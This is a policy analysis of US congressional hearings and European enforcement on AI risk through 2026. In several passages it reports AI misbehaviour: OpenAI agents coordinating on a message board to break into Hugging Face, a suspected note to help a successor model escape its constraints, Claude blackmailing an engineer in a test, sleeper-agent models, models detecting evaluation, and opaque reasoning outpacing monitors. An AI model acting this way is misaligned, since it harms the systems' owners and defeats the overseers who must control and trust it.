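Without a federal reporting rule, members of Congress rely on what companies volunteer and what witnesses tell them. On September 30, 2026, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

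Senators asked about loss of control, but they also discussed China, legal liability, fraud and harm to children. A hearing's topics depend mostly on who called it and what the committee members want from it.

### Who sets the subject

House and Senate rules divide legislation among committees by subject. No committee has sole jurisdiction over AI, so a chair can usually find some part of it to examine. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, leads two Senate subcommittees. He examined chatbots and children in the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, and hacking by AI agents in the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. This resembles the "subsystem shopping" that Jacobson and colleagues described in state legislatures, except that a senator with two subcommittees doesn't have to persuade anyone else to take the issue.

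The committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing, writes its title and invites most of the witnesses. The rules generally entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses, but it often accepts just one. Members usually get only a few minutes each for questions, so they can raise other subjects but can't pursue them very far.

The response to the Hugging Face breach shows how much control of the House matters. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They gave OpenAI until August 24 to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. But Republicans ran the House, and Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) notes that only Speaker Mike Johnson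 could get the chief executives under oath.

On September 10, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions of his own and asked for documents by October 1, The News International reported in *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). As a chair, he could also schedule a hearing, which he held the day before the deadline.

Hawley's inquiry covered only OpenAI, while the House Democrats had written to both OpenAI and Anthropic. His choice is easy to defend, because the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face breach, was OpenAI's. But in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to look for systemic failures, and an inquiry into one company is likely to miss problems that its rivals share.

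### Five hearings

| Hearing | Committee | Witnesses | Main subject | Connected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on China | A defense think tank's president, an AI policy advocate, Anthropic's head of policy | Staying ahead of China | Bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies |
| *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation*, September 3, 2025 | House Judiciary | British politician Nigel Farage, a Christian legal group's lawyer, an app industry lobbyist, a law professor | European rules as censorship | Second hearing in February 2026 |
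| *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, September 16, 2025 | Senate Judiciary, crime subcommittee | Three parents, a children's advocate, a psychologist | Self-harm and suicide | Document requests to five companies |
| Hearing on AI and cybersecurity, June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Google, a frontier developers' association, a security start-up, a digital rights group | Protecting critical infrastructure | Another hearing set for December 10 |
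| *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | METR, two other AI safety groups, a law professor, an industrial security firm | AI agents that hack on their own | Liability bill announced the day before |

### From China to loss of control

The House China committee announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that members would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. But Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

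Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about research in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. He also asked about research on "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before turning harmful. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that safety testing might reduce such risks, but Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark assured members that the United States could win the AI race, then called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because "we have to get safety right". This gave members of a committee on China a reason to raise safety while staying on their own subject. This argument also suited Anthropic, one of the companies in the race.

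After the hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked in writing which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. Clark (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic was committed to reliable and steerable systems. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to drop its own limits on military use.

On the same day, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill on the hearing's original subject. The No Adversarial AI Act would keep AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies. Even members who take loss of control seriously may find it much easier to write a bill against Chinese software. At a later hearing of the same committee, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, the witnesses came from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute,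 according to Representative André Carson's office. None of those organizations mainly studies loss of control.

Mowshowitz called the June 2025 hearing progress but complained of "way too much obsession with 'beat China'". He writes about AI risk and considers it grave, so he picked out the exchanges about it. A record of how much time each member spent on each topic would be much better evidence than a few striking quotations.

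### Censorship in Europe

The House Judiciary Committee's hearing examined Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which mainly govern online platforms, not the companies that train AI models. Jahangir and Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *US House Judiciary Hearing on ‘Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation’* that the hearing led to "partisan feuding over what counts as 'censorship'".

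Democrats rejected the hearing's subject. In *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement* (2025), published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, the committee's senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin of Maryland, argued that Republicans were using a "so-called free speech crisis in Europe" to distract from Trump's own attacks on the First Amendment. Raskin replaced the Republicans' culprit with Trump, whereas Krishnamoorthi had accepted that China was a problem and added a second danger.

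Members learned little about the laws from either party's argument. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU’s Digital Rules* (2025), called the hearing "political theater" and said it did little to clarify what the rules contain. The criticism seems fair, because the committee later widened the subject instead of examining it more closely. For the follow-up hearing on February 4, 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's *Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2026) also listed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which is about competition, and two laws on corporate sustainability. Members could attend a hearing that broad without learning whether any European rule makes AI safer.

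### Chatbots and children

Hawley's chatbot hearing stayed much closer to its title. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about the deaths of their sons. According to Senator Hawley's office in *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), a third parent, who used the name Jane Doe, said Apple's app store had presented Character.AI as "fun and safe" for children aged 12 and over. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

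The office wrote that Hawley held the hearing "to expose the growing harms to children". Under *Watkins*, exposure alone would not justify a hearing, but Hawley also had legislation in mind. Within six weeks he had joined Democrats on two bills, one to let people sue AI developers under product-liability law and one to ban AI companions for minors.

The witnesses also asked for more than child protections. IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reported that all five wanted some form of required safety testing, and that child-safety advocates and AI safety groups were finding more common ground. Required testing is useful to both groups because testers can check a model for dangerous advice to teenagers and for dangerous help with weapons. It is less useful to AI safety groups if the law covers only products that children use.

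Two days after the hearing, Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for all their communications about chatbot policies (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). His list nearly matched the one the FTC had used a week earlier for its study of companion chatbots, but it left out Elon Musk's xAI. If the FTC had reason to ask xAI about minors, Hawley probably did too. Still, the parents had testified about other companies' products, and one omission is weak evidence that he was sparing a political ally.

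### Before and after the break-ins

In early June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face breach, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The committee's Republican majority titled its summary *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The opening statement, transcribed in Tech Policy Press's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, warns of coding tools built on foreign models that "we cannot fully vet" and calls AI agents an entirely new way to attack American networks.

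House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) blamed the administration, saying that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025 and that Trump's "attacks" had weakened it. Both parties had a reasonable point about security, and each chose the part of the problem that suited it. But the next major incident came from an American company's agents, and neither a ban on foreign models nor a larger CISA would necessarily have stopped it.

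At Hawley's hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that frontier models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that humans could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," and said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English or fully understandable, and that they had no reliable way to deal with this.

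Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more concerned about what comes next. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. Humans would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what the systems were doing. Kokotajlo warned that tests would reveal less and less, because models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

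He also said that there had been several rogue groups of agents, but that METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on OpenAI's premises. That complaint is a good argument for using subpoenas. Hawley had invited Sam Altman to testify, but Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice, but private meetings are a poor substitute for a hearing because nobody is under oath and the public doesn't hear what is said.

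### Back to China, and to liability

Several senators from both parties answered these warnings by pointing to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage.

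Ernst's remark was about a pause, but Kokotajlo had asked for less than that. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to perhaps 10 percent, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. A senator could still object that the cut would help China catch up.

Gallego instead challenged the premise. He doubted that China, having "severely restricted the internet and social media," would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. His point about China's domestic controls is fair, but those controls did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

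Hawley turned the discussion to liability, a subject he knew from the chatbot hearing. He described AI agents as products and said, "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes.

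Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, supported part of this approach. He told senators that existing state injury law and the FTC's powers could already cover some incidents, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He wanted strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

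Liability makes sense when an agent crashes the systems of a hospital or bank and costs it money. It is much weaker protection against the catastrophe Kokotajlo fears. If the damage exceeds everything a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit no longer makes the company more careful, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Lawmakers worried about that case need rules that apply before the harm, such as the evaluations during training that Hobbhahn recommended.

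Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attacker who used AI to target a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, not because of liability or control of models. Gaudette said that AI makes familiar attacks faster and easier, and that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks.

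The hearing also divided Hawley from his party. Trump had met AI executives the day before and called the voluntary safety commitments they signed "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not just rely on such commitments. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, began with the familiar concerns of fraud and harm to children but also asked about incident reporting, which would help with larger dangers.

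### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the hearing to promote a bill he and Hawley introduced a year earlier, on September 29, 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day. CAISI's existing tests of American models are voluntary.

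The Energy Department is a plausible choice because its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets and have large computers. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" is more awkward. According to Roll Call, it includes loss of control and a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, but also a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Including these broader harms may attract senators who care more about jobs or monopolies than rogue AI. But although testers can try to make a model evade its controls, no laboratory test will show how it would affect the labor market.

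The bill's introduction less than two weeks after the chatbot hearing is only weak evidence that the parents' testimony produced it, because Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. The hearing may have helped them find an audience for an idea they already had, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The bill had still not become law by the fall of 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that broader negotiations had stalled too, and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The next day's testimony did not produce a quick agreement. The FTC and eight states acted against OpenAI in October, but the FTC and Florida had both taken steps before the hearing, so Congress was probably responding to events as much as directing them.

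Some members of Congress kept working on AI safety. In early October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In November lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). A caucus can draft bills and recruit supporters but cannot issue subpoenas.

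### Hearings after January 2027

The outgoing Congress still has hearings scheduled, including one on December 10 titled *Not If, But When*, in which the House subcommittee that met in June is due to examine "Frontier AI, Encryption Risks, and America's Readiness for a Major Incident". Three of the four announced witnesses come from cybersecurity companies or an industry coalition, and the fourth is from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The title implies that a serious incident will happen and suggests that the hearing will focus more on coping with one than on preventing it.

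When Democrats take control in January, they will choose the subjects of hearings. To pass most bills, they will need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. They can call hearings without either, which makes hearings one of the easiest ways for them to act on AI.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a new select committee on AI. On November 19 he wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, he named cyber and biological risks and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build better ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and said that the committee would help position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". The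 letter has an electoral motive, but it also addresses catastrophic risk more specifically than the White House's March framework did.

Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee in September, before the Democrats' victory, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). A select committee could build expertise that existing committees lack. But unless the Senate gives it power over legislation, it will have to pass its findings to the chairs of other committees, who may not want to share control of the subject.

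Van Hollen, who had made AI central to his campaign for leader, replied with a somewhat different plan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he proposed a bipartisan joint committee, stronger oversight by existing committees, and bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for their products. He also wanted scrutiny of export controls, how AI companies raise money, and how data centers affect affordability. Each of these topics could take months of hearings, and some have little to do with catastrophic risk.

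The Senate's leader will also have to decide how much of this happens in public. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, called this a consequential mistake and asked for open hearings. Closed sessions can be useful for discussing security flaws that attackers might exploit, and they may encourage executives to speak more freely. But they prevent outsiders from knowing whether a senator pressed an executive on dangerous capabilities or used the time to talk about China.

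Hawley will lose both of his chairmanships in January. His hearing on rogue agents was closer to the Democrats' position than to Trump's, so a Democratic successor could easily continue that inquiry. The hearings on European censorship are less likely to continue, since Raskin is in line to lead the House Judiciary Committee. The China committee will exist in the new Congress only if the House votes to renew it.

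## Do the same pressures shape enforcement in the European Union?

House Republicans held two hearings on the claim that European internet rules censor Americans. The European Commission enforces those rules against the largest companies and also negotiates trade with the Trump administration, so fining an American company risks new tariffs on European exports. Many European companies and some governments also fear that strict rules will leave Europe further behind in AI. These two pressures mostly give European officials a reason to hold back, whereas political agendas in the US have often given officials a reason to bring a case.

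### Who enforces what

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

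These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The office also enforces the act's bans and transparency rules for chatbots whose developer made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms. National authorities handle most other AI products, and many countries have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025.

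The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission supervises them directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI therefore answers to one Commission team for how people use ChatGPT and to another for the model behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarizes, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

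National data-protection authorities enforce Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires them to be independent of their governments. The AI Office has no such protection. It is part of the European Commission, whose members include a trade commissioner who has good reason to worry about how the US government will react to a fine.

### Grok and the undressed photos

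Elon Musk's xAI built Grok into X, where users could ask the chatbot to edit a photo and post the result publicly. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress people. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was one of the people targeted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and it was not a neutral observer, since X had once sued it. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* attributes a narrower figure to the group and The New York Times, at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

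Officials had warning of Grok's problems. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) points out that Grok produced explicit images of real people in August 2024 and that reporters had documented requests to "remove her clothes" by mid-2025. On September 19, 2025, the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about its antisemitic posts, according to background material that IT-Online published.

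X restricted the image tool to paying subscribers on January 9, which mostly left those subscribers able to keep abusing it. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that X changed course under pressure from European regulators, and that its measures still had not convinced a Commission official.

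| Authority | First formal step on the images | Legal ground | Strongest remedy | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Investigation of X, January 12 | Duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act | Fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or a court order blocking X | X tightened Grok two days later; case still open in February |
| California's attorney general | Investigation of xAI, January 14; cease-and-desist letter, January 16 | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices | Lawsuit for penalties and an injunction | Still investigating in February |
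| European Commission | Investigation of X, January 26 | Duty to assess and reduce risks under the DSA | Fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Still open in December |
| US federal agencies | None against X or xAI by mid-February | Criminal law on intimate images and child abuse material; consumer-protection law | Prosecution, penalties or an end to federal contracts | Agencies kept using Grok |

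Ofcom's action was probably the most effective of the four, though other pressures contributed. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a day or two earlier, and the story was front-page news around the world. X announced its main restrictions before the Commission opened its case, so that case can't have caused them.

The law each authority used affected what it could examine. Ofcom said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok app created images, so its case was about X. California could pursue xAI for making the images. The Commission's case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the DSA articles that X may have broken. This approach spares the Commission from having to prove that any particular image was illegal. If X never seriously considered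 that people would misuse an image editor in this way, that alone could be a violation.

Other European authorities opened their own cases. French police searched X's Paris offices on February 3 as part of a criminal investigation, and Ireland's data-protection authority opened an inquiry two weeks later.

The restrictions did not fully work. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, told investors that the legal risk from Grok exceeded €460 million. On December 3, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the Commission's investigation as unfinished. She asked what regulators could achieve on more contested content if they could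 not enforce the law in a case about child abuse material.

The Commission's choice of X as a target fits the size of the harm, because no other large platform had published millions of images like these. European leaders might also have enjoyed punishing Musk, who had campaigned for a far-right party in Germany and often insulted them, but the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, before he became Trump's ally.

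The American government's restraint is harder to explain by risk. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would use Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Branch adds that the Energy Department was trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before the department had finished its own testing and impact assessment. Six weeks after his Grok announcement, Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

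Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns on AI safety, and his claim that Washington did nothing is slightly too strong. Four months earlier, the FTC had ordered xAI to report on chatbots and minors, and in January the Senate voted to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Justice Department promised to prosecute people who make child abuse material with AI, though this blamed users rather than xAI.

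American law is now stricter than EU law on how quickly platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US and the UK require removal within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The American rule took effect in May 2026, so the FTC could not have used it against X in January.

### Italy and DeepSeek

A national regulator can act much faster than the Commission. On January 28, 2025, days after DeepSeek became famous, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's owners what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

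Procedure explains much of the difference in speed. The GDPR lets a regulator restrict the use of personal data immediately and investigate afterward. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the Garante didn't need to wait for a regulator in another country. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's authority takes the lead on its use of data. DeepSeek also made the decision easy by denying that the law applied to it.

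The Garante had treated American companies in much the same way. In early 2023 it issued similar orders against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. ChatGPT returned to Italy about a month later, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and added an age check. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court. This record makes rivalry with China an unlikely motive for the DeepSeek order.

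The order had narrow effects. DeepSeek disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it. Italy's competition authority also opened a case because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its answers could be made up, and closed it when the company promised better warnings. Neither authority dealt with how hackers could use the model.

### American retaliation

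On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, which Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) describes as the first fine under the DSA. X had sold "verified" check marks to people whose identity it did not verify, kept poor records of its advertisements and refused data to researchers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, although it did not require X to remove anyone's posts.

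The US then retaliated. On December 16, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named nine of them, including Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral. A week later, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed's group counted the Grok images that began to flood X within days of the ban.

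The threats continued in 2026. When British ministers discussed banning X over Grok, an American under secretary of state said nothing was "off the table" in response. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July.

The Commission is not known to have dropped a case because of these pressures. It opened the Grok investigation a month after the visa bans, and it also designated ChatGPT under the DSA. On December 3, 2026, it announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

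The size of X's €120 million fine is also poor evidence that the Commission gave in, though many people thought it was small for a company owned by the world's richest man. X's revenue is probably only a few billion dollars a year, so the fine may not be far below the limit of 6 percent of annual revenue if the Commission counted X alone.

There is better evidence that trade can affect timing. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its power in online advertising. According to Reuters, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the decision because the US had not yet lowered its tariffs on European cars. The delay was short, and the Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine a few days later. But the delay became public only because officials talked to reporters, and a case that officials never open for fear of tariffs leaves no public record.

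A platform's size explains the European Commission's enforcement choices better than its nationality does. The American complaint that Europe singles out American companies is partly right about the effect, because most platforms large enough for the strictest rules are American. But the Commission has also made preliminary findings against TikTok, which a Chinese company founded, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. In 2025 it opened cases against four large pornography sites, all run by companies registered in Cyprus or the Czech Republic.

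### The digital omnibus

Pressure from Washington and industry may have had more influence on the law than on individual cases. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to simplify EU technology law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect shortly before the act's main rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026.

| Rule | Date before the omnibus | Date after the omnibus |
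|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring or lending | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content from systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | No such ban | December 2, 2026 |
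| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The best argument for the delay was that the AI Act relies on detailed technical standards to specify how companies should comply, and the standards bodies had not finished them. A hospital supplier, for example, would have had to follow rules whose details did not yet exist. This argument supports waiting until the standards are ready, but not the broader claim that regulation is holding Europe back.

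That larger claim became popular after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind in technology. He criticized the burden of EU rules, but he also blamed expensive energy, scarce investment and a divided market. Delaying the rules on hiring software will not give European start-ups more computing power.

Critics answered that the delay would leave job applicants and borrowers unprotected for another 16 months and penalize companies that had already prepared. The Commission proposed the delay, although Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner for technology, has argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

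American influence on the omnibus is hard to measure. The Trump administration had long complained about the AI Act, and in August 2025 the EU promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". But Airbus, Mistral and other European companies had also asked for a two-year pause on parts of the act, so the Commission might have proposed a similar delay without American pressure.

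Legislators postponed rules on everyday harms such as discrimination but kept the original date for duties on catastrophic risk. This is roughly the reverse of the priorities in the White House's March 2026 framework.

Public anger over the Grok scandal led the European Parliament and national governments to add the new ban on sexual images to a law meant to loosen the rules. The Commission had not proposed the ban. It began to apply on December 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The AI Office would enforce it against Grok, because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model.

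Grok is only part of the problem. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found deepfake pornography, or traces of it, for 50 members, 46 of them women. They confirmed that manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online. For most of the 50, they found only traces, such as a page that put a member's portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. Most of this material was on small sites, which are not subject to the DSA's strongest duties and are often outside the EU. A fine on X would not affect those sites, and the new ban will help only if officials can find who runs them.

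### The AI Office and the break-ins

The AI Office gained its powers less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Agence Europe) reports that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the safety unit. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

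At first the Commission only talked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported these talks about the incidents on July 31. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24 and says that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions.

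*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mainly companies that were not already talking to the AI Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Those two companies, which had the best-known incidents, may therefore have faced only informal questions that summer.

In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when it had arrived. The date matters because the act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. If the report was late, the Commission could have a fairly simple case without having to judge how well OpenAI contains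 its models.

On September 11 Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials probably learned more about dangerous capabilities from those tests than from the threat.

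Five days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a gentler approach. She said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from her own party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

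In October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models, and the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic became more formal. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

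The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office questioned both companies, whereas Florida, Senator Hawley and the eight states that sued in October pursued only OpenAI. The Office's questions also closely match what went wrong.

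However, by December 6, 2026, four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal case under the AI Act over the break-ins, fined a developer or restricted a model. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their answers.

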